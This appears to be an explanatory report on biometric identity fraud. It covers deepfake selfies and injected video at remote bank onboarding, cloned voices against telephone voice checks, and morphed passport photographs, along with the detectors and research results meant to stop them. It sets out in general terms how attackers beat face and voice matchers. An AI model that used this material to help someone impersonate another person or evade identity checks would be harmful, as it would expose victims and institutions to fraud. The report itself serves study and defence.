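| Where the identities came from | Flat advertisement, social media | Lost identity cards | Lost identity cards |
| What the fraudsters falsified | The selfie | The portrait on the card | The portrait on the card |
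| Basis for the account | Criminal conviction | Police statements | Police and government statements |

These success rates, 68% and 83%, come from groups that had done well before police caught them. Groups that failed at the first few banks and gave up would probably never reach the news, so the figures don't measure the chance that any given fake will pass.

### Other cases, and what vendors count

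Digital certificates are also a target. People in Spain use these electronic credentials to sign documents and deal with public offices online, and in 2026 Spanish police arrested a man after 38 attempts to obtain them. He appears to have acted alone. A certificate in someone else's name may be more useful to a criminal than an account at one bank, because many institutions accept it as proof of identity without repeating the face check.

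In a larger case in Indonesia, the security company Group-IB said in 2024 that it had found more than 1,100 attempts to get past one financial institution's identity checks with AI-altered photographs, as part of loan applications. The count comes from a company that sells fraud protection. It also doesn't show how organised the fraud was, because the attempts could have come from a thousand people or from a handful who kept trying.

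Brightside mentions vendors' estimates that deepfakes account for roughly one in five biometric fraud attempts, and warns that the companies behind such figures have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. Vendors also count what their own detectors flag, and when attackers are rare, most of the people flagged can be honest customers. A rise in the count might come from more attacks, a more sensitive detector or more clients. Police figures can't resolve this uncertainty, at least in Hong Kong, where the government says the force keeps no breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities.

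### Why a stolen face stays stolen

The fraudsters in these cases needed other people's documents and faces, and seem to have got most of them without technical skill. The victims in Amsterdam thought they were applying for a flat. Brightside says Dutch reporting also pointed to old data breaches as a source.

In February 2024 Group-IB described a more technical method of theft, in which malicious phone apps, aimed mainly at people in Thailand, posed as official services and prompted victims to record their faces and photograph their identity cards. This gives the thief a face and an identity card that match, and the recording shows the face from more angles than a passport photograph does.

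A passport office can replace a stolen passport, but the new one will show the same face. One partial remedy for stolen templates is to scramble each template with a secret key before storing it, so that after a breach the operator can change the key and make the stolen version useless. This does not protect someone whose photograph or video criminals have obtained, because they can present the face itself to any system that accepts it.

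Most people show their faces in public and many post them online, so a face check can't depend on the face being secret. It can be secure only if the bank establishes that the picture was just taken and shows a live person in front of a real camera. Banks find this the hardest part of the check when applicants open accounts remotely.

Victims may find out late. In Hong Kong, someone who notices a fraudster's loan on their credit record can ask for a correction, and the lender or credit agency then has to investigate, but this depends on the victim noticing the loan in the first place. The government says neither the banking regulator nor the credit agencies keep statistics on how often identity theft damages credit records.

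### Checking the phone as well as the face

Injected video may show no sign of having been filmed from a copy, so defenders look for evidence of its source. Brightside notes that the 2025 revision of the US federal identity guidelines makes detecting injection attacks an objective at the higher assurance levels.

Device integrity checks test whether a phone's software has been altered. The phone's hardware uses a secret key to sign a statement that the operating system is unmodified and the bank's app is genuine. A fraudster who has altered the phone to feed in false video should be unable to produce a valid statement. However, honest customers with old or modified phones may also fail the check, and a bank that accepts applications through a laptop's web browser gets much less of this evidence.

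Virtual-camera detection checks whether the video comes from a real camera. A real camera has a known set of resolutions and frame rates, slightly irregular timing and a faint pattern of noise from its sensor, and a virtual one may not reproduce all of these. The detector and the virtual camera both run on a machine that the attacker controls, so a check that works today may stop working once someone studies it.

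Motion sensors provide another way to detect injected video. A hand-held phone always moves slightly, and its sensors record the movement. When the phone tilts, the background in the picture should shift at the same moment and in the matching direction. In an injected video, the background moves independently of the phone, unless the attacker has also forged the sensor readings. The comparison is less informative if an honest user props the phone against something, and it is impossible on a desktop computer.

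Each of these checks can be useful even if it can be beaten. An attacker who can't inject video has to show a fake to the camera instead, where presentation attack detection may catch it. But no test of the selfie, including these checks, would have stopped the Hong Kong groups, who could send a real selfie from an ordinary phone.

### Random gestures against live face swaps

Banks can also try to make the face swap fail visibly. A live swap has to redraw the victim's face many times a second, and extreme angles or a hand across the face can cause errors. Firc and colleagues tested which gestures help. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 as somebody else. For the 72, they used two face-swap programs and 24 false identities. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling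 or covering the mouth. The deepfake detector had not been trained on output from either program.

The full system let through two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks tested, one more miss would have raised the first figure to 4.2%. A bank with the same rejection rate would turn away about 11,000 of every 100,000 honest applicants.

The researchers measured what the gestures contributed using a statistic called the AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still, so the detector ranked about 12 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. It averaged 0.988 across the gestures, or about one wrong pair in 100.

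The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in detecting face swaps came from the gestures themselves, because the gestures also supplied more video. The still segment lasted two seconds, while the gestures added several more stretches, and averaging over more video makes almost any noisy score more reliable. The results for single kinds of gesture suggest that the extra video mattered. Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 for one program and from 0.910 to 0.943 for the other, but with only six volunteers neither gain was clearly different from zero. Facial expressions made no clear difference. A longer recording of people sitting still would have separated the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

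Covering part of the face made fakes from one face-swap program harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. The researchers had set that program up to cope with objects in front of the face, which may explain the drop, but they did not test it without that feature. They describe the finding as exploratory because it was one of eight such comparisons. Still, the result suggests that a gesture chosen because it defeated an older face swap may not defeat a newer one.

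The attackers also took longer to satisfy an instruction, typically 3.6 and 4.0 seconds with the two programs against 3.1 seconds for a genuine user, partly because the software needs time to draw the face. On its own, the delay gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session, which is too weak for a decision but possibly useful alongside other evidence. Faster hardware would presumably shorten the delay, and an older person following instructions on a slow connection might look like an attacker. The volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group and sat in daylight in front of a good webcam, so a bank should expect different error rates.

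### Comparing with the registered face

Better selfie checks do not solve the problem of altered identity documents. Soon after the April 2025 arrests, Francis Fong Po-kiu, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify the faces of all Hongkongers. He said a false card and a false name can fool an electronic check if they match.

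One remedy is to read the document's chip with the phone. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's photograph with a digital signature, a code that only the issuing authority can produce but anyone can verify. If a forger changes the photograph, the signature no longer matches it. Another remedy is to compare the selfie with the image the government already holds. In mainland China, according to the legislator's question to the Hong Kong Government, banks can send an applicant's identity number, name and photograph to a police database and get the result at once.

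Hong Kong is combining the two through its digital identity app, iAM Smart, which can read the chip in an identity card and compare the data with immigration records in real time. The banking regulator planned to start testing this for remote account opening during 2026. The government maintains that banks' existing measures "have been effective", which is hard to reconcile with a group that succeeded in 19 of 23 applications.

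Chip reading and selfie checks can each catch fraud that the other misses, as the known cases illustrate. The man in Amsterdam worked at least partly from copies, which have no chip, so a compulsory chip reading would probably have stopped those applications. The Hong Kong groups used lost cards. If they had the physical cards, the chip would have worked, but it would have supplied the owner's photograph, and the fraudster's own selfie would no longer have matched. They would then also have needed a fake selfie, which injection detection is meant to catch.

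Both depend on fraudsters having no easier way to open an account. iAM Smart is voluntary and had more than 4.5 million users at the end of May 2026, in a territory of about 7.5 million people. Banks must therefore keep another route open for everyone else, and fraudsters will choose that one. A register can also hold a false image if somebody used a morphed photo to obtain a genuine document.

### What repeated attempts add up to

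Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, so the number of attempts an attacker is allowed matters. The formula for accidental matches across many stolen identities applies here too. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 41% in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5) and 98% in 38, the number in the Spanish case. At a 1% success rate, 38 attempts would still give about a 32% chance.

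Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A 10% success rate could mean that every fake has a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, or that one fake in ten always works and the rest never do. In the second case, submitting the same fake five times still gives only a 10% chance of success. Submitting five different fakes gives a 41% chance that at least one works in either case. A bank that allows retries should therefore worry most about applicants whose pictures change noticeably between attempts, and should avoid telling them which check they failed.

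Limits on attempts help most when they apply to the attacker as well as to each identity. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group with 100 stolen identities can expect to open about 41 accounts when the bank allows five independent attempts per identity, and about ten when it allows one. If the bank recognises after three applications that they come from the same source, and blocks the rest, the expected number falls to 0.3.

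A bank can link applications that share a phone, a network connection, a delivery address or a face. According to Brightside, ABN AMRO posted a debit card for each new account, so the delivery addresses for dozens of cards might have revealed a link. The faces might have too, because the man blended his own features into every selfie. Forty-six pictures make 1,035 pairs, so a search that detected the resemblance in only 1% of pairs would find about ten on average.

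Such searches, like watchlists, also flag innocent people. With a false match rate of one in a million, comparing each applicant with 50,000 recent ones would produce a false hit for about 5% of applicants. Innocent applicants can also be linked because families share addresses and students share internet connections. A link is a good reason for an employee to compare the two applications, but not to refuse either automatically.

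A bank can also link only the applications it receives. The second Hong Kong group spread its 23 applications over seven institutions, an average of about three each, which might not look unusual to any of them. A single platform now administers all of Hong Kong's pension schemes, which the government says makes it easier to spot connections between suspicious cases. To do the same, banks would have to share information about applicants, including many who have done nothing wrong.

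## Cloned voices and telephone banking

Some banks check a telephone caller's identity by voice. The customer enrols by speaking briefly, and the bank stores a template of the voice. When someone calls under that customer's name, software compares the caller's speech with the template. KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?* likens this to a fingerprint check, because the software looks for patterns specific to one person. ABA Banking Journal (2024) points out that the check takes place during a call the customer is making anyway.

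As with faces, engineers train the matching model to ignore passing differences, such as a cold, a new phone or different words. The model therefore relies on fairly constant features, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth. A voice-cloning model learns to reproduce these features, so a good clone scores well for much the same reason that a good photograph of a customer does with a face matcher.

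### What a telephone call leaves out

A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 sound samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz. Any signs of a fake voice above that limit are lost before the call reaches the bank. The network also compresses the sound with a codec, a program that discards detail listeners will hardly miss and adds small distortions to both genuine and fake voices.

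Video gives a detector more evidence than audio alone, including whether the lips match the sound, and a bank's app can also check the phone itself. On an ordinary call, the bank receives only a few seconds of degraded speech and the caller's number, which fraudsters can falsify.

### Replayed, converted and synthetic speech

The simplest fake is a replayed recording of the victim. It matches well because the voice is real, but it contains only words the victim has already said, so it works best against a bank that always asks for the same phrase. Playing it through a loudspeaker also leaves traces of the loudspeaker and the room in the sound.

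With voice conversion, the fraudster speaks and software changes the voice to the victim's while keeping the words and timing. Synthetic speech starts from text instead. Both can produce sentences the victim never said, so asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops a replayed recording but not these two methods. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, note that current models can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and take no specialised expertise to use.

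### A detector beside the matcher

A caller who claims to be a customer may be that customer, an impostor speaking in his own voice, or an impostor using a fake voice. The matcher is good at rejecting impostors who use their own voices. A spoofing detector looks for signs that the speech is artificial, regardless of whose voice it is. The bank needs both, because an impostor's own voice is genuine speech, which the detector is not designed to reject.

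The bank can require a caller to pass each test separately or combine the two scores into one. Averaging them is risky because a very close voice match may offset signs that the speech is fake. One team in the ASVspoof challenge, an academic competition in detecting fake speech, took the lower of the two scores, so that a caller had to do well on both.

The organisers measured the whole system with a single cost:

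cost = 1.58 × M + 0.16 × I + 0.84 × F

Here M is the share of genuine callers rejected, I the share of ordinary impostors accepted, and F the share of fakes accepted. The weights assume that 5% of calls are fakes and about 1% come from ordinary impostors, and that accepting an impostor or a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine caller. A system that accepted every caller would score 1.

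Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *ASVspoof 5*, report that their matcher had an equal error rate of 5% on ordinary impostors and much higher rates on fakes. Without a detector, the matcher had a cost of 0.69, which the best combined system reduced to 0.08. A real bank presumably receives far fewer fakes than one call in 20, so it would have to give more weight to the error of rejecting genuine callers.

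### The ASVspoof 5 results

ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the challenge, drew 53 teams in 2024. The organisers took genuine speech from audiobooks that nearly 2,000 people had recorded with their own microphones. Contributors cloned these voices and tuned the fakes against trial versions of a matcher and several detectors, as a determined attacker might. The final test contained 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data. Seven were adversarial examples, in which the contributors had altered the fake speech further to mislead the detector, the matcher or both.

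The lowest equal error rate among teams that trained only on the challenge's own data was 8.6%. Among teams that could start from large models already trained on other speech, it was 2.6%. Two standard detectors that had done well in earlier editions of the challenge had equal error rates of 29% and 36%.

For teams limited to the challenge's data, the hardest attack to detect was an old technique that joins snippets of recorded speech, while two recent cloning methods were among the easiest. With the large pretrained models, the old technique became one of the easiest to detect.

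The top-ranked detector would also have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the threshold was about −0.64, on a different scale, so every recording scored above it. The organisers showed that a simple conversion of the scores largely fixes the problem. An equal error rate cannot reveal this fault because testers find the threshold after seeing the right answers, whereas a bank has to choose one beforehand.

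The 2024 scores are now history. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes a detector, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on the same test, and cites four other commercial products at between 0.38% and 0.79%. But developers have had two years to study these 16 attacks, and success on a familiar test may not carry over to other recordings. Wang and colleagues had already seen this when they ran four of the five best detectors from the challenge on older collections and on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet:

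| Recordings | Equal error rate across the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone track | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians online | 6.9% to 14.7% |

All four detectors did worse on fakes from 2015 than on much more advanced ones from 2024. They had probably learned features specific to one collection of recordings, including how its genuine speech sounds, as well as more general signs of synthesis.

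ASVspoof 5 differs from telephone banking in other ways too. Its speakers were all reading audiobooks in English, and they don't talk like customers asking about a payment. The telephone track assumed an injection attack, in which attackers feed fake speech directly into the line. Earlier editions also included replayed speech, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) recounts, but this one did not. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer competition that uses speech recorded in everyday conditions.

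### Current voice models against a matcher

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of the defence against current cloning models. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each, and played the results to a matcher with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Despite this low rate, the matcher accepted 43% of the speech produced by voice conversion, and 56% and 83% of the speech from two text-to-speech models.

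The paper's abstract calls the verification systems "commercial", but the matcher was a research model that the researchers trained on public data. There seems to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 of a named commercial voice check against current clones, so a bank's own system may do better or worse than the research model.

The researchers' spoofing detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three speech generators whose output it was trained on. On clips from eight other generators, the rate rose to 24.8%. That test used only 326 clips, 169 of them fake, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%. Many clips came from public demonstrations, and differences in recording may explain part of the increase. Even so, the new generators raised the error rate far more than a new language did. On two English test sets, the rates were 3.5% and 4.6%.

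If 83% of fake voices pass a bank's matcher and 0.83% pass its detector, about 0.7% pass both, assuming the two make independent mistakes. If 24.8% pass the detector, about 21% pass both, and the bank also turns away a quarter of its genuine callers.

Background noise raised the detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.2%, but training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.6%. Engineers can prepare a detector for noise because they know roughly what it will sound like, but they can't collect examples from voice generators that don't exist yet.

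### After telephone compression

Compression makes simple detectors much less accurate. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a detector on 36 measurements of clean speech and tested it on speech compressed with various codecs. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. A version with only four measurements was worse on clean speech (17.0%) but slightly better after compression (22.9%). All four describe the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which lies mostly within the frequency range a telephone carries.

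Larger detectors cope better. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports equal error rates between 2.9% and 4.5% across the codecs in ASVspoof 5, with the highest rate on the most compressed speech. The same detector's rates ranged from 0.5% to 7.7% across kinds of attack, so for a detector of this quality, the kind of attack seems to matter more than the codec. Averages can still hide weak spots. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), which describes one of the challenge entries, reports an error rate of 1.2% on uncompressed speech but a severe loss of accuracy with one telephone-band codec.

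Neural codecs compress speech with a neural network and rebuild it at the other end, much as a speech generator does. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that they weaken detectors far more than conventional compression does, especially detectors that have learned to treat a codec's traces as signs of a fake. The ASVspoof organisers left neural codecs out of their telephone track because telephone networks don't normally use them. If calling apps adopt them, a genuine customer's voice will reach the bank with some of the same traces as a fake.

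### Deceiving a model and deceiving a person

Criminals can use a cloned voice to get past a bank's voice check, which defeats an AI system, or to persuade an employee to make a payment, which deceives a person and need not involve the failure of any AI system. News reports tend to group these crimes together, but a better spoofing detector on the customer line does not protect an employee who answers a call on their own phone.

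In the largest recent case in Europe, fraudsters stole €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller with the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) also describes the use of messages, emails and a cloned voice.

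The sources told Reuters that about €53 million had since been recovered and €36 million was still missing, which leaves some €6 million unexplained. They did not mention a voice-verification model. Using one to check who was giving the order would not have helped the finance department, because the order really did come from the chairman. Calling the chief executive or the law firm on a number the bank already had might have exposed the fraud.

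The American case is similar. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people over frauds that allegedly cost companies more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the defendants used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image and told an employee to contact lawyers about a confidential deal, then impersonated the lawyers and had the employee wire the money. No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

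One of the alleged victims was a bank in Rhode Island, which lost about $2.7 million. The indictment describes the deception of employees, although a count of "AI attacks on banks" might well include the case. Much of the method was old-fashioned. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one defendant mainly played the lawyers, using a handwritten script designed to stop victims from talking to colleagues.

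Some cases could involve both an attack on an AI system and the deception of a person. If a call-centre employee resets a password because the screen shows a voice match, the system has wrongly accepted the clone and the employee has relied on the result. Similarly, if a company ran a spoofing detector on calls to its staff, a clone that deceived an employee would also have evaded the detector. Neither the Fideuram reports nor the American indictment, as reported, describes such a case.

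### Known defeats and the banks' response

The best-documented defeat of a bank's voice check was a journalist's test rather than a crime. In 2023 Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his own account at the British bank Lloyds by telephone. He could then see his balance and recent transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Cox was the account holder, so he did not face all the obstacles a criminal would, but the test showed that a clone could pass a check in actual use.

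There appears to be no confirmed case of criminals defeating a bank's voice model, though this finding is provisional without a systematic search of court records. ABA Banking Journal states that criminals have used voice deepfakes to get into accounts, but this general statement doesn't establish a particular case. Such a crime would also be easy to miss, because the victim sees only that money has gone and the bank may record an account takeover without examining the call.

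Banks have nevertheless begun to rely less on voice alone. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes work on "stepped-up verification" (additional proof of identity) in response to cloned voices and video. In October 2026 Italian banks explained their safeguards against cloned voices to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore (*Voice cloning e banche*, 2026). It is hard to find evidence that any named bank or public agency has withdrawn its voice check altogether. Some may have done so quietly, since a bank can stop relying on voice matches without telling its customers.

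A bank can reasonably keep voice matching as one check among several. It still stops ordinary impostors, and a bank that dropped it might fall back on questions about birthdays and addresses, which thieves can answer with stolen data. The bank can accept a voice match for balance enquiries but require confirmation in its app before changing a phone number or sending money to a new account. A cloned voice would then be of little use to a thief who did not also control the customer's phone.

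## One passport photograph that matches two people

The digital signature on a passport chip proves that the issuing authority stored the photograph there, but not that the photograph shows only one person. If an applicant submits a morph, a picture blended from two people's faces, and the passport office accepts it, the office signs the blended face and issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO also blended faces, but he never got an authority to put a blended face in a genuine document.

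The fraud breaks a basic rule of international travel. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets passport standards, calls for a biometric feature that links each document to its legitimate holder. Busch (2023) sums up the rule as "One individual - one passport" in a set of slides titled *Morphing Attack Detection*.

Typically, one of the two people is wanted by the police or has no right to travel, and the other is an accomplice with a clean record. The accomplice applies in his own name, so every detail on the form is true, and the clerk sees an applicant who looks like the picture. The first person then travels on the passport. An officer who examines the paper or reads the chip finds nothing wrong, because the document is real, and a watchlist search uses the accomplice's name.

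The photograph has to look like an ordinary picture of the applicant and also match both people in face recognition software. Any two faces can be morphed, but *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) notes that an alert official would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman. A morph is much more convincing when the two people are of the same sex and race and similar in age, and morphs of siblings or twins are even harder to catch.

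### A template between two people

A face matcher treats templates as arrows and measures the similarity of two templates by the cosine of the angle between them. If the accomplice and the criminal do not look alike, the angle between their templates is about 90 degrees, and their similarity is about 0. An arrow halfway between the two is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to either person is cos 45°, or about 0.71. More generally, if the two templates have a similarity of s, the halfway arrow has a similarity of √((1 + s)/2) to each. For look-alikes with s = 0.3, this is about 0.81.

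The gate compares the passport with a fresh photograph, which never matches the old one perfectly. Suppose a new picture of a person usually scores 0.7 against an old one, and the gate's threshold is 0.35. If the accomplice and the criminal do not look alike, each will score about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, against the halfway arrow, which is lower than an honest traveller's usual score but well above the threshold. The operator could raise the threshold to 0.6, but the gate would then reject many honest people whose passports are several years old.

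These numbers are illustrative, and a real morph's template need not be exactly halfway between the two people's templates. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) describes it more loosely as lying in the region between them. This fits experiments in which morphs scored highly against both people.

A more accurate matcher does not solve the problem. It gives lower scores to photographs of different people, so an operator can lower the threshold without raising the false match rate. The lower threshold helps two people who share a morph just as much as it helps an honest traveller with a nine-year-old photograph. Busch calls this the "morphing attack paradox".

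Recent tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support this. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises results for five leading developers, which NIST researcher Mei Ngan presented at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, the developers' matchers came to reject far fewer genuine users, but their vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. NIST hopes that morphing may become less of a problem if developers can build matchers that tell twins apart. This makes sense, because such a matcher must tolerate much less variation around each template.

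### Measuring how well a morph works

Because the false match rate covers only comparisons between strangers, researchers measure vulnerability to morphs with the mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR. For each morph, let a be the highest score from any live photograph of the accomplice, and b the highest from any live photograph of the criminal. With threshold t:

- MMPMR = the share of morphs for which a ≥ t and b ≥ t.

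The photograph has to match both people, since one that matches only the accomplice is useless to the criminal. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing public evaluation, sets the match threshold, t, so that the matcher has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

One successful match may be luck, and a morph that gets past one company's matcher may fail on another's. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), the international standard numbered 20059, therefore uses a table called Morphing Attack Potential, or MAP. Each entry has a row number r and a column number c:

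- MAP[r, c] = the share of morphs that match both people on at least r photographs of each, in at least c face recognition systems.

Busch gives an example with five photographs of each person and four systems. In it, 85% of the morphs match both people at least once in at least one system, and 28% match both people on all five photographs in all four systems. The morphs that match every time are the most useful to a smuggler, whose customer may pass through several countries with different equipment.

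The standard includes a note that such a test is not a security evaluation. MAP covers only the matcher, so a morph with a high score might still fail if a clerk notices something odd about the picture.

### From blended photographs to generated faces

Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni of the University of Bologna first described the attack in *The Magic Passport* (2014). Early morphing software moved the landmarks of both faces (matching points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth) to shared positions, then blended the skin and colours. This preserved much of both identities but could leave double edges around the irises, nostrils or lips, which a forger had to retouch.

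Later methods used neural networks to generate a new face from the two originals. One of the earliest produced images only 64 pixels wide, too small for a passport. Its successors produced large, realistic images but gave less control over whom the result resembled, so for years landmark morphs remained the more effective attack. Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, have changed this. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Kiran Raja, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, considers diffusion morphs the hardest to detect. NIST has added two diffusion methods to its test.

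*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026), by the Bologna researchers, compared a new generative method of morphing faces with older landmark methods. It tested them on three commercial matchers, each set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows the share of morphs that matched both people, using one live photograph of each.

| | At least one matcher | At least two | All three |
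|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces, seven landmark methods | 97.3% to 99.7% | 89.9% to 98.9% | 70.2% to 95.9% |
| Real faces, new method | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic faces, six landmark methods | 89.3% to 94.2% | 78.3% to 86.7% | 55.8% to 74.0% |
| Synthetic faces, new method | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |

The 98.7% is close to the worst possible result for a border agency, but it comes from one collection of faces. On the synthetic faces, three landmark methods did better than the new one across all three matchers. The older methods were also effective enough that smugglers hardly needed anything better, since even the weakest got 70% of the real-face morphs past all three matchers.

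### The trade in shared passports

Smugglers were selling morphed passports by 2021. That September, Matjaž Torkar reported for the Slovenian police that officers at Ljubljana airport had found more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. Busch, who cites the report, describes a professional service that provided Albanian citizens with a Slovenian passport and a route through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada.

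According to Busch's slide, the Albanians applied for the passports. But Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, which draws on an interview with him, describes a photograph that blends the faces of an Albanian traveller and the Slovenian to whom the passport belonged. The magazine's version fits the method better, because a Slovenian could apply under their own name. Busch also told the magazine that people in Mali buy passports with morphed photographs to reach Europe.

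A shared passport is less likely to be reported than a stolen one, because an accomplice who has sold the use of it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Border agencies are therefore less likely to be looking out for its number. But whoever arranges the sale has to find a citizen who resembles each customer and is willing to take the risk, which probably limits how fast the trade can grow.

Estimates of the size of the problem vary widely. Busch's slides from April 2023 mention "1000+ reported cases" but give no list, period or counting method. Science Norway writes that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 such passports, but its source also appears to be Busch, so the two publications are not independent evidence for the number.

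A survey by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on manipulated identity photographs, points to a much smaller total. According to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, 20 agencies from 19 countries had responded, including passport offices and border police. About half had never found a morph, and the others had each found between one and five, or roughly 50 at most in total. Some had recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of image manipulation. The Slovenian police alone found more than 40 morphs in a year, so both counts could be right if a few police forces found most of the morphs and did not answer the survey.

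Neither count includes undetected morphs. Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration checks. Those checks can reveal a traveller who doesn't speak the language of his supposed country, but a well-prepared traveller with a good morph leaves only the record of an ordinary crossing. One of the cases they cite was a protest rather than a crime, in which activists got a photomontage into a passport in 2018.

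### Detecting a morph from one picture or two

A passport office may have nothing to compare a new applicant's photograph with. Single-image detection therefore relies on traces of blending, such as distorted irises or unnatural skin texture. It can also use camera noise, because every camera leaves a slightly different pattern in its pictures and a morph of two photographs may mix two patterns.

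Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with a trusted picture of the person presenting it, such as one taken by an airport gate's camera. It can use information about identity as well as signs of editing. In the earlier example, both contributors scored 0.5 where an honest traveller would usually score 0.7, and a detector can treat the lower score as a warning.

Some differential detectors pass the difference between the two templates to a program trained to recognise morphs. Others try to subtract the live face from the passport photograph and reconstruct the remaining face, which should be the accomplice's if the photograph is a morph. Jin and colleagues blend the passport photograph with the live picture and measure how much closer the result is to the live face. This should make little difference if both pictures show the same person, but it brings a morph closer to the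 criminal's face.

Geometry suggests that this last method can improve on an ordinary similarity score only because blending two pictures does not exactly average their templates. If it did, the increase in similarity would depend only on how similar the pictures already were, and a genuine but old photograph could produce the same increase as a morph.

Ageing is a problem for every differential method. Frøy Løvåsdal, of Norway's police directorate, told the iMARS workshop that detection becomes much harder for both people and algorithms as a photograph approaches ten years old. Surgery or an injury can also change a face, and a poor camera can lower the score.

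Testers report two error rates, which correspond to APCER and BPCER but apply to a stored photograph instead of a live presentation:

- MACER (morphing attack classification error rate) = morphs classified as genuine ÷ all morphs.
- BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate) = genuine photographs classified as morphs ÷ all genuine photographs.

### How far the detectors have come

In 2020, single-image detectors were nearly useless in practice. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that they generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The one clear exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique, probably because it had learned the traces of that technique more than those of morphing in general.

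Ngan and Grother write that single-image detectors work well on morphs from a generator they trained on but still often do very poorly on others, while differential detectors are more consistent across methods. At the May 2026 workshop, Ngan presented a leading differential detector that catches roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. In 2020, the best differential detector caught at least 84% of morphs in NIST's tests, but only when it was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of genuine photographs.

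A general-purpose AI model can also detect morphs if it gets suitable instructions. Ramachandra and Li (2026), in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, showed pairs of photographs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, without training it on morphs. With an instruction they wrote themselves, it missed 70% of the morphs. They then had a model write 50 alternatives, chose the one that performed best on separate photographs, and tried it on the test pairs. With that instruction, GPT-4o missed 19.17% of the morphs and raised no false alarms.

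This looks better than NIST's 72%, but the test was very small. The figures imply 120 morphs and only 40 genuine pairs. A detector that wrongly flags 7% of genuine pairs in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them. All 23 morphs that GPT-4o missed were made with a landmark method, the oldest kind of attack in the test. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so current models may well do better.

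### Printing hides the traces

Some countries still accept a printed photograph, which the passport office scans. The printer turns smooth colours into dots, the paper scatters light and the scanner adds noise. These changes can hide the faint traces that single-image detectors rely on.

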